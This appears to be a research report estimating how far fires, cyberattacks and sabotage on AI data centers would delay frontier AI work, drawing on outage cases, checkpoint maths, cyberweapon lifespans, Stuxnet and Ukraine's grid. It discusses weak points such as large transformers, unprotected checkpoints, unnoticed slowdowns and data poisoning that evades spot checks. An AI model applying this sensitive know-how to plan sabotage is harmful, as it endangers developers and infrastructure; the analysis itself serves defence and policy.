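The Strasbourg site belonged to OVHcloud, a French cloud company, and had four working data centers, SBG1 to SBG4. Just after 12:30 a.m. on March 10, 2021, a fire broke out in the SBG2 rooms that held batteries and backup power equipment. It destroyed SBG2 and parts of four of the twelve rooms in SBG1, according to *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by the French accident investigators BEA-RI. The report cites public estimates that about 3.6 million websites were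 unavailable at the peak. OVHcloud later expected the fire to cost it about €105 million, according to company stock market filings reported by Data Center Dynamics.

South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs computer systems for ministries and local governments. A fire at its main data center in Daejeon on September 26, 2025, destroyed 96 systems, and staff switched off another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine. Officials later raised the total number of affected systems from 647 to 709.

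| Days since the fire | Strasbourg | Daejeon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 11 | First restarts in the surviving buildings | 25% of systems |
| 21 to 23 | 99% of most services in SBG3, which kept its servers; 24% of physical servers from SBG1 and SBG2 | 50% |
| 35 to 37 | 85% to 99%, depending on the service | 89% |
| 44 to 49 | 94% of all affected services | 98% |
| 95 | No public figure | 100% |

The Strasbourg figures come from OVHcloud's own updates, *Laatste informatie ons terrein in Straatsburg* (2021) and *Fire at our Strasbourg Site* (2021). OVHcloud counted a service as recovered even if the customer got an equivalent one in another city. The Daejeon figures are government counts that Asia Business Daily reported as they came out, in articles from *'NIRS Fire': 25.2% of Paralyzed Administrative Systems Restored* to *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*.

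Much of the delay affected machines that had not burned. At Daejeon, 357 systems were running again after 21 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. Even if all 357 were among the undamaged systems that staff had switched off as a precaution, almost 200 others in that group were still down.

At Strasbourg, firefighters could not work until the electricity was off across all four data centers. OVHcloud began restarting the surviving buildings a week later. Two days after that, smoke in an SBG1 battery room forced staff to cut power to two buildings again, and restarting resumed only on March 22. More than 80 specialists then cleaned soot from servers in SBG3, up to 600 or 700 a day. An attack that broke one part of an AI site could also leave intact chips idle if they shared power or cooling with the damaged part, or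 if staff had to inspect them before restarting them.

Both operators restored the most important or easiest systems first, and a few difficult ones took much longer. South Korea graded its systems by importance, and by day 35 it had restored all of the top grade and 89 percent of the total, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Information Resources Recovery Rate Nears 90%... All First-Grade Systems Fully Restored*. The government moved the last 13 systems to another center in Daegu. They were the only ones still down after day 49, and recovery finished on day 95. One of the burned systems, a shared drive for officials' files, held 858 terabytes and had no backup.

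Early forecasts were also too short when equipment was destroyed. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reported that, three days after the Daejeon fire, the government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 burned systems. The last systems took three times as long. On April 2, OVHcloud aimed to restore 95 percent of one type of virtual server within two days, but it took two weeks. An operator's first public estimate after physical damage is therefore weak evidence of how long the outage will last, and a rival government would know even less than the operator.

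OVHcloud recovered as fast as it did partly because it builds its own servers. It released 2,000 from stock on the morning of the fire and raised production at its factory in northern France from 1,500 a week to more than 3,000. At that pace, replacing the 14,046 servers lost in SBG2 would take just under five weeks, compared with more than nine at the normal rate. It also had room for them at other data centers in France, London, Frankfurt and Warsaw. But six weeks after the fire, OVHcloud had only just decided to rebuild the burned site, under a plan that would take many months.

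A cluster of 100,000 AI chips has nearly as many servers as OVHcloud lost, but an ordinary data center hall could not power or cool them. Replacement servers would have to go into another AI facility with spare power, and few such facilities are empty. An AI developer's recovery at another site could therefore easily be slower than OVHcloud's, even if the new chips had already shipped.

### The parts that take longest to replace

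An operator rebuilding a site has to wait for whichever essential part takes longest to arrive. That is often a large transformer, which lowers the voltage of grid power to a level the site can use. Manufacturers build these to order for a particular voltage and layout, and a limited number of factories can make the largest. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025.

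Switchgear (the breakers and switches that distribute power and isolate faults) and large generators can also delay repairs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which is based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, reports that many critical data center components are on multi-year back order, but gives no figures for individual parts. Among cooling equipment, pumps, valves and pipes are fairly standard, while a large chiller is more likely to need a special order. The air-cooled site at New Carlisle has less cooling equipment to lose than Colossus 2.

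Advanced chips are mass-produced to one design, so a buyer does not have to wait for a custom product. But they account for much of a site's cost, and other customers have already ordered most of the supply. Politics can make replacement even harder. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to struggle to replace the American-designed chips in the Yandex data centers that Ukraine struck in October 2026.

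Published lead times probably overstate the delay for a rich company. They describe how long a new customer waits, but a developer that is building several sites at once already has transformers, generators and chips on order. It could send these to the damaged site, or pay another buyer for its place in the queue, as Saudi Aramco did with hard drives. A transformer made for one site may not suit another, though this is less of a problem if the company uses the same design everywhere. Diverting parts also delays the site they were meant for, so the company still loses some computing there later. Harris and Harris also think that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for key components.

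Those powers would help less if the parts came from the attacker's own country. Harris and Harris say that Chinese companies make many of the transformers, generators and other components that American data centers use, and they expect China to delay shipments quietly if it comes to see those data centers as rivals to its own. This is a prediction, and they want the United States to make more of the parts itself, but China does have an incentive to delay. It could lengthen an outage without a second attack by filling the victim's order last, and the victim would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary backlog.

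The fires and the lead times suggest that an owner with suitable space and equipment elsewhere could restore most of the service in one to three months. An owner that has to repair the same site and has no spare for a large custom part could need six months or more, and over two years if it had to order the part and wait the normal lead time. A stockpile of spares would shorten that repair considerably.

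### Can a cyberattack do this kind of damage?

Cyberattacks can break heavy machinery. In the Aurora test in March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States used a cyberattack to wreck a 27-ton diesel generator. Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) described a real attack in its annual report for 2014. Intruders at an unnamed steel mill caused failures that prevented staff from shutting down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage.

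These cases and the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke show that software can cause physical destruction, but they are much less informative about AI facilities. The Aurora generator could produce about 2.25 megawatts, and New Carlisle would need about 550 such machines at peak. The researchers also had a test site to themselves and only one generator to damage. To shut down a large facility, an attacker would have to damage many machines, or find one that the whole site depends on, before staff noticed and disconnected the rest. The BSI published no repair time for the steel mill, so that case gives no estimate of recovery time either.

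Some safeguards also work without any network. Chips slow down and then switch themselves off when they get too hot, and electrical equipment often has protection that trips on its own. A cooling failure is therefore more likely to stop an AI cluster than to destroy it. Damage on the scale of the Strasbourg fire, which burned down a building, would occur only if those safeguards also failed.

No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large transformer or a hall full of AI chips. A cyberattack that caused physical damage would most plausibly break a few important machines but leave the building sound, which is narrower damage than in the Gulf. The operator would avoid structural repairs but would still have to wait for parts. Losing a large transformer could in principle keep a site down longer than the fire that burned thousands of OVHcloud's servers, because OVHcloud could build new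 servers in weeks and nobody can build a large transformer that quickly.

### The $20,000 estimate

The best-known estimate for an AI site comes from Harris and Harris, brothers who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. In April 2025 they wrote that a $20,000 to $30,000 attack could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. Perrigo publicized the claim in the TIME magazine article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

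The number combines two people's spoken judgments, neither of which came from a test or a published calculation. A former special forces operator who visited a data center with the brothers said that an attacker who already had the necessary parts could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The brothers then asked the site's head of security how long it would take to get back online, and the answer was "A year? Six months at least."

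The estimate also appears to concern a physical attack, given its place under the heading "Physical security", the word "strike", and the operator's background. Harris and Harris discuss cyberattacks elsewhere in their report. The $20,000 figure is therefore probably not the price of a cyberattack.

The public version leaves out the method, the component and the reasons the security chief gave for the delay. Outsiders cannot check whether the site had a spare, whether losing that component would stop every building or only one, or whether the owner could have run part of the site in the meantime. They also cannot tell how well the estimate would apply to a much larger facility such as Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates cost about 18 times as much as the site.

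TIME also saw only a redacted version, so Perrigo's article adds no independent confirmation. It does report the brothers' claim that somebody had attacked a specific component at a similar data center, and that the attack would have closed the facility for months if it had succeeded. That would be important evidence if anyone could verify it, but the site, date and component are all secret. Perrigo also quotes Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in support of the wider warning, but Allen was talking about China's ability to steal designs from AI companies, not about this attack.

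The duration is easier to judge than the price. Six months to a year is plausible for a site that loses a large part and has no spare, since it is shorter than the ordinary wait for a transformer and similar to the outage in the Gulf. Customers would probably lose service for much less time if they could move to another site, as most AWS customers in the Gulf did and as OVHcloud arranged for those whose servers had burned. The price matters less for deterrence between states, because a government would willingly pay a thousand times as much to stop a rival's main AI site for half a year.

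Harris and Harris also report that simple, cheap additions to a building would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Owners have had more than a year and a half to install them, so the $20,000 figure may be out of date for the most important sites.

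## How much AI work does an outage cost?

Downtime is the period for which a facility is out of service, while delay is how much later a project reaches its goal. A developer that loses a site for six months may finish its next model only slightly late if it can move the work to other sites. If the attack also destroys saved work, the delay may be much longer than the outage.

### What a stopped training run loses

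The more often a developer saves checkpoints, the less work it loses when a training run stops, but each save delays training. J. W. Young worked out a good compromise between the two in 1974, and engineers still use it. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives it in a few lines.

Let C be the time for which each save holds up the training, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between checkpoints. Between two failures the developer saves M/T checkpoints, which costs CM/T in time. The failure then destroys half an interval of work on average, or T/2, because it can come at any point between two saves. The total, CM/T + T/2, is smallest when its two parts are equal, which gives:

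T = √(2CM)

If a cluster fails once an hour and a save takes one second, the best interval between saves is about 1.4 minutes, and the average failure destroys about 42 seconds of work. If a save takes 30 seconds, the best interval is 7.7 minutes and the average loss is just under four minutes. Restarting takes additional time. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), the average failure destroys half an interval of work, whatever the statistical pattern of the failures. Even an attack just before a save would destroy only one full interval of work.

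Recovering work after an attack on an entire site depends on checkpoints stored outside the cluster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint after every training step, with less than 0.9 percent overhead, by copying it to other machines in the same cluster. This works well when one machine fails, but an attack that wiped the cluster could destroy all those copies. Developers typically send copies to remote storage only every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. At Meta, 100 steps take about 33 minutes, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). An attack that stopped such a run would destroy about 17 minutes of work on average, which is negligible compared with a ten-day outage.

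### How often runs fail without an attacker

A large training run normally needs all its chips at once, so one broken part can stop the whole job, and bigger clusters stop more often. In an example from *MCCL* (2026), a 100,000-GPU cluster would probably have its first failure within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

The best-known record comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and hardware caused 78 percent of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a small cluster of newer chips. The other figures in the table come from Wan and colleagues and from Salpekar and colleagues, except the 2.6-hour figure, which assumes eight GPUs per server.

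| Training job | GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cluster, 2026 | 504 | 3.2 days | No public figure |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | No public figure | Up to 97% |
| Meta, Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 3 hours | Over 90% |
| Meta, recurring job, 2026 | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95% to 97% |
| Meta, estimate, 2026 | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with a new method |

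Frequent failures and slow restarts are leading developers to change how they train, as the last row shows. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes and found that a conventional restart took up to ten, which can leave only eight minutes for training. Their new method splits the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a part fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue after a pause of about three minutes.

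The 44 percent figure depends heavily on the estimated failure rate. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster would stop only about once every 50 minutes, and ten-minute restarts would leave 80 percent of the time for training even without the new method.

An attacker gains little by stopping a run briefly, because developers already restart large runs many times a day. Ten extra ten-minute interruptions a day would take up about 7 percent of the run's time. But operators might mistake them for ordinary failures on a cluster that already had 80 a day.

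Automated recovery replaces a few broken machines with spares. This practice doesn't prepare a developer for losing a whole site, because no operator keeps 100,000 spare GPUs.

### From downtime to delay

Suppose a site holds 20 percent of a developer's computing capacity and is down for ten days. If a project can run only at that site, it loses ten days. If the developer can spread the work over its other sites, which hold the remaining 80 percent, it does eight days' work in ten days and falls two days behind. In general, the delay is between the full downtime and the downtime multiplied by the site's share of capacity.

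An outage can delay some projects more than others. The developer could move its main training run to another site and stop less urgent work there. The main run would then lose only the time needed for the move, while experiments or customer service would lose computing. But if the rest of the company is waiting for a model that only the damaged site can finish, the outage delays everyone by ten days, even though the site has only a fifth of the chips.

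The amount of AI work lost in an outage depends on how much computing it stops as well as how long it lasts. Tom's Hardware reports in *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, and took several buildings offline for days. In March 2026, only two of the site's eight buildings were running AI jobs. Epoch AI estimates that by July the site had the capacity of about 1.02 million H100 chips, so OpenAI could now lose far more work in an outage of the same length.

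It is less clear how easily a developer can spread one training run over several sites. According to Lockwood, Google trained Gemini at several sites and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, a practice called *multicluster training*. Multicluster training does not by itself protect a run from an outage. Gemini's chips trained in step, so losing one site would probably have stopped them all until engineers reconfigured the run.

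Google DeepMind has since tested a looser arrangement called Decoupled DiLoCo. Groups of chips train separately and send updates to a central program, which merges those that have arrived without waiting for failed groups. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with artificial failures, training continued after entire groups were lost. If one of four equal regions dropped out, such a run could continue at about three-quarters speed.

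The published comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, splitting the chips into eight groups kept 88 percent of the cluster's time useful, which Douillard compares with 27 percent for conventional training. But *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also reports 58 percent for conventional training that can drop failed machines and continue. The simulation covered scattered chip failures, not the loss of a region for ten days. Meta has also trained a model with 2 trillion parameters, more than 150 times as many as Google DeepMind's test model had.

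A two-day delay is therefore realistic for serving models and running small experiments, if the developer is willing to displace other work. The delay for its largest training run would be closer to ten days, unless engineers had already prepared the run to move and had compatible chips elsewhere.

### If the checkpoints are destroyed too

The delay is much longer if the attack also wipes the checkpoints. Suppose the attack comes on day 60 of a run that uses the whole site, and no copy survives. The developer loses ten days to downtime and has to repeat 60 days of training, so the run finishes 70 days late if it can use only that site. If the developer could spread the repeated work over all its sites, the 60 lost days would equal 12 days of its total capacity, and the delay would be 14 days, compared with two if the checkpoints had survived.

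A weekly copy at another site would limit the lost training to seven days, and sending one is easy. Wan and colleagues note that the optimizer data, which a run needs to resume, take about six times as much memory as the weights. If the weights are stored at two bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint for a 2-trillion-parameter model would be roughly 28 terabytes, which a 5-gigabit-per-second link could send in about 12 hours. But the copy would have to be out of reach of anyone who controlled the first site's management systems, unlike CloudNordic's backups.

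Training methods also improve while a run is under way, so repeating lost work can take less computing than doing it the first time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about a quarter in 60 days, so the developer might repeat the 60 lost days of training in about 45. To get the full benefit, it would have to change a training recipe it had already tested at scale, and the new recipe might fail.

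### Silent corruption

If silent errors begin on day 40 of a run and staff discover them on day 60, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before day 40. It loses at least 20 days of training even though no machine has been down. On average, the loss is the time taken to detect the errors, plus half the interval between checkpoints, plus the time spent on the restart and any investigation.

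Researchers disagree about whether slow detection of errors should change how often a developer saves its work. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the best interval between saves is slightly longer than the detection time. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula for the interval still holds. The second view seems more convincing, because late detection adds the same loss whatever the interval.

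The developer also needs to keep checkpoints for longer than it takes to detect an error. If it kept only the past week's, an error discovered after 20 days could force it to restart from the beginning. Saving 28 terabytes every 33 minutes would fill more than a petabyte of storage a day, so a developer will probably delete most old checkpoints. Keeping one a day for a 90-day run would take about 2.5 petabytes, a small expense for a company with a $30 billion site.

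#### Detecting faulty hardware

Silent corruption also happens without an attacker, because some chips occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error. Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to such errors, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta's later 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions from silent corruption or related numerical errors. Staff traced them to only seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. ByteDance engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to identify one group of faulty machines.

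Faster detection could reduce the loss to seconds. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) presents a check that flags suspicious updates and recomputes the latest training step. The check worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

Some errors are harder to notice, even with the close performance tracking that MIRI's argument relies on. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into the training of two small models and compared the effects on the loss, a running measure of how badly a model predicts. The largest immediate jumps in loss faded as training continued. Other errors barely changed the loss at first and could escape monitoring, but left the largest deviation at the end.

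Xia and colleagues recommend doing the most vulnerable part of the calculation twice and comparing the results. Together with their other safeguards, this increased running time by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. Their first experiments used models with only 124 million and 135 million parameters, so we can't tell from them how much damage similar errors would do to a frontier model.

These checks are also designed for chips that fail by accident. Calculating something twice exposes a random fault, but if an intruder had altered the software, both calculations could give the same wrong answer. Comparing different machines is a stronger test because it could also reveal tampering, as long as at least one of them ran clean software. Meta looks for faulty chips by running identical training steps on many servers and comparing the results. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes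 a similar comparison between healthy machines and faulty ones from a production fleet.

#### Poisoned data and slow machines

Hardware checks cannot detect poisoned training data, because the chips process the bad data correctly. Help Net Security describes research that found the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a model stays nearly constant regardless of the training set's size. The same number of samples makes up a smaller share of a larger set, so random spot checks are less likely to find them.

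Good records make it easier to recover from poisoned training data once someone finds it. Meta's training system records its position in the data at every step, which would let staff identify the checkpoints saved before the first bad sample. If they discovered the poisoning only after the run had finished, they would have to retrain from one of those checkpoints or try to correct the completed model.

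An attack could also slow a cluster without corrupting anything. *MCCL* describes hardware that keeps working at reduced speed, sometimes for thousands of training steps. A 5 percent slowdown that went unnoticed for 100 days would set the work back five days. Developers are getting better at locating the machines responsible for stalled jobs. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. But those failures stopped the jobs completely, and a slight slowdown is harder to distinguish from normal variation.

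### How the delays compare with leads in AI

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report in September put China's open models about four months behind the leading American models, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

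A delay can also be measured against the pace of AI progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The table's last column shows how much shorter the developer's time horizon would be on a given date than without the outage.

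| Outage at a site with 20% of capacity | Delay | Share of a 93-day lead | Reduction in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, work spread over other sites | 2 days | 2% | 1% |
| 10 days, work tied to the site | 10 days | 11% | 6% |
| 10 days, work tied to the site, 60 days of training lost | 70 days | 75% | 36% |
| 6 months, work spread over other sites | 36 days | 39% | 20% |
| 6 months, work tied to the site | 182 days | 196% | 68% |

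On these figures, a software attack that leaves the checkpoints intact erases a small part of the lead. An attacker could erase the whole lead only by destroying months of work or heavy equipment, and only if the developer couldn't continue elsewhere. The last row is an upper limit, because a developer that lost its main site for six months would rent or build capacity somewhere else.

The American lead may also be larger than 93 days, because public scores leave out unreleased models. Anthropic had three in October that were better than anything available to the public, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* But China may have unreleased models too.

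A company's lead is much easier to erase than a country's. The leading American developers are nearly level. The blogger Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that they tie at 62 points on one widely used index if Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 runs below its maximum setting. One of them could easily lose first place after a ten-day delay. But the others would keep working, so the American lead over China would hardly change unless the attack hit several companies at once.

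A day's delay loses more progress when research is moving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much the company's own AI is speeding up its research. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If METR is right, an outage could slow research even when it doesn't interrupt a training run, because the AI systems that help the researchers also need computing capacity.

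A single outage delays a developer's progress but doesn't necessarily slow it afterwards. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the growth of time horizons as proportional to the growth of computing. In that model, a developer that repaired its site and kept expanding would return to its old rate of progress, a few days or weeks behind schedule. To reduce that rate, an attacker would have to keep disrupting the developer's sites or slow the construction of new ones.

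## How fast do defenders adapt, and how much does a second attack achieve?

If each attack closes a facility for only a week or two, an attacker would have to repeat it many times to hold back an AI project for months. Cyberattacks are harder to repeat than missile strikes, because most cyberattacks depend on a weakness that the victim doesn't know about, and an attack tends to reveal it.

### Why an attack uses up its own opening

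The most valuable openings for an attacker are zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) describes what has to happen before an attack through such a flaw stops working. The victim has to notice the attack, and somebody has to work out which flaw it used. The software's maker then has to write a fix, called a patch, and test that it doesn't break anything else. Finally, users have to install the patch.

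The patch protects everyone who installs it, including people the attacker never targeted. If a state used a flaw in common scheduling software to shut down one AI developer's site, it could find itself no longer able to use that flaw against all the other developers.

An attack's effective window is the time during which it impairs its target, before the defender restores service or closes the opening. The window can be long if the attack goes unnoticed. In data that Hall and Rowe cite, attacks through zero-day vulnerabilities lasted 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. These figures are a better guide to espionage than to outages, which users notice at once.

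Defenders who notice an attack don't always patch the flaw behind it. The University of Bath, for example, reopened its supercomputer without knowing how the intruders had gained control.

Installing a patch is often the slowest step. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, put about 600,000 websites at risk. A patch came out in April 2014, but only half of those sites had installed it two months later. Attackers can move much faster, partly because they can study a patch to find the flaw. Hall and Rowe describe a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched on November 11, 2014. Somebody published a working attack the next day, and attackers were using it by November 14. NotPetya, the malware that crippled Maersk, spread partly through another Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched 15 weeks earlier.

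Attackers have the most success exploiting a flaw within two years of its disclosure, according to an advisory quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024), because over time more users patch or replace their systems. A large AI developer should patch faster than most, since it has professional staff and thousands of nearly identical servers. But it may have to interrupt a training run to install a patch, and its older cooling and power controls may rarely be patched.

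Cyberweapons are often described as both single-use and perishable, but Hall and Rowe treat these as separate properties. A single-use weapon stops working because somebody has used it, while a perishable one eventually stops working even in storage, because someone else finds the flaw it exploits or a routine update happens to remove that flaw. They draw on the political scientist Max Smeets, who calls cyberweapons transitory and says how long one lasts depends on the flaw, the means of access, the intended effect, and the behavior of both attacker and defender. Smeets thinks this transience favors great powers, presumably because they can afford to replace the weapons they lose.

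### How long a flaw lasts in storage

The best data on unused flaws come from a private group of researchers who found them and wrote exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), examined more than 200 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's discovery and its public disclosure. The interval was less than a year and a half for a quarter of the exploits and more than nine and a half years for another quarter. For exploits that the group had bought from outsiders, the average was only 1.4 years.

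In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the stockpile. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict how long a flaw would last, such as its type or the platform, and found none that were statistically significant. An attacker therefore can't easily tell which flaws in a stockpile will last.

Some flaws will never be patched because the maker no longer maintains the software. Ablon and Bogart call these flaws "immortal." They matter more for a building's industrial controls than for its servers, which AI companies replace every few years.

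Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may not be typical. The data also show how often flaws became public, but a government would want to know how often a rival intelligence service had secretly found the same flaw. The 6.9-year figure may be too long for flaws used in sabotage, because it measures survival before disclosure, and a destructive attack would probably lead to earlier disclosure.

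A complicated attack may also need several flaws at once. If flaws expire at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years means each has about an 87 percent chance of lasting another year. An attack that needed four independent flaws would have about a 56 percent chance of still working a year later.

### When a state would use a capability it might lose

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model the choice between using a capability now and saving it. They define two probabilities:

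- Persistence (P) is the chance that the capability will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it.
- Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does use it.

The owner knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake in future years. The best policy is to choose a threshold T and use the capability only when the stakes s are at least that high. Let q be the chance that this happens in a given year, G the average gain when it does, and w the value today of a gain of one unit next year. The capability's total value V is then:

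V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers years when the owner attacks, gains G, and keeps the capability with probability S. The second covers years when the owner waits. Solving for V gives:

V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The owner chooses the threshold that makes V largest. High Persistence favors waiting, because an unused capability will probably still work later, while high Stealth favors early use, because the capability will probably still work after it is used.

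Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Suppose each year's stakes are the number rolled, and w is 0.9. Shutting down an AI facility would be a conspicuous attack, so take S as 0.1, and P as 0.87, RAND's average. The attacker should wait for a roll of 4 or more. If the stakes double with each number instead (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32), the attacker should wait for a 5 or a 6. International politics is more like the second case, since a war matters far more than an ordinary year. A decade without attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody can attack, because a rival may be saving its capability for a crisis.

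Strategists had already drawn opposite conclusions from the short life of cyberweapons. Martin Libicki expected owners to save them for when they mattered most, while Andrew Krepinevich feared that owners would rush to use them before they expired. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, either view can be right, depending on P, S and the stakes.

A fix can take much longer than Axelrod and Iliev expected, as one of their cases shows. In September 2010 China, which supplied 97 percent of the world's rare-earth exports, stopped exporting them during a dispute with Japan over a detained ship's captain. Japan released the captain within three days. Other countries then invested in their own production, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China could no longer coerce them in this way. But when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, some carmakers had to stop production. New mines and refineries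 take years to build, far longer than the days a defender may need to install a patch.

### Stuxnet and the argument over delay

Stuxnet is the best-known cyberattack on a project that rival states wanted to slow down. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred from international nuclear inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at the plant in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak, so it lost about 11.5 percent of them. Axelrod and Iliev put the loss at 1,000 out of 5,000, perhaps because they counted only machines in operation.

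Some of those centrifuges would have broken anyway. Officials close to the inspectors told Albright and colleagues that failure rates could reach 10 percent a year in normal use. A batch of badly made parts could also have caused the failures, though that explanation doesn't fit the timing well.

Iran recovered quickly from Stuxnet because it had designed the plant for frequent replacements. By February 2010 it had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in the worst-affected section. Yet over the previous three months, the plant as a whole had produced enriched uranium significantly faster than before. Axelrod and Iliev report that Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) notes that Iran did this under sanctions that banned it from buying nuclear equipment. Enrichment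 later stopped again. Albright, Stricker and Walrond asked in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010) whether Stuxnet was responsible, but the cause was still unclear at the time.

Estimates of the delay range from about six months to nothing:

- Axelrod and Iliev think six months is probable.
- Albright's institute concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not stopped the stockpile of enriched uranium from growing, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011).
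- Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London found no setback at all. The summary of her article, *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, describes the claim that Stuxnet stalled the program as "easily refuted".

The Cato Institute, an American think tank, supports the skeptics by pointing out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. That growth is consistent with a six-month delay. Iran added about 1,500 kilograms a year, so losing six months would have left it with about 9 percent less in 2013. Barzashka herself accepts that the program might have grown faster without the attack. The three estimates also measure different things, and an attack can slow the installation of new machines while the existing ones produce more.

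In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, Barzashka argues that Stuxnet made Iran more careful about protecting its nuclear sites, so later cyberattacks on them would be harder. She also calls the attack a net benefit to Iran if it wanted a bomb, because other countries thought the program had suffered a major setback and Iran could progress quietly.

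But the first attack, Stuxnet, also used up spare parts. The Iran Times, quoting Albright's institute, reported that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. About 9,000 were in place, and routine failures and Stuxnet had each broken another 1,000. That would have left enough for 1,000 to 4,000 replacements. At the lower end, a second attack of the same size would have exhausted the supply, and a third would have caused a lasting loss.

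### Ukraine's electricity grid

Ukraine offers a clearer series, because the same Russian military hacking group attacked the electricity grid repeatedly over almost seven years.

| Date | Target | Customers or load affected | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three regional power companies | About 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours |
| December 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's consumption | Just over an hour |
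| April 2022 | A regional energy company | None, according to Ukrainian officials | None |
| October 2022 | A substation | No public figure | No public figure |

In 2015, Ukrainian staff restored power by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. The outage was short because the grid, unlike an AI facility, could work without computers. The companies ran with limited automation for months while they repaired the control systems. They learned that they needed crews ready for manual work and a stricter separation between office computers and grid controls.

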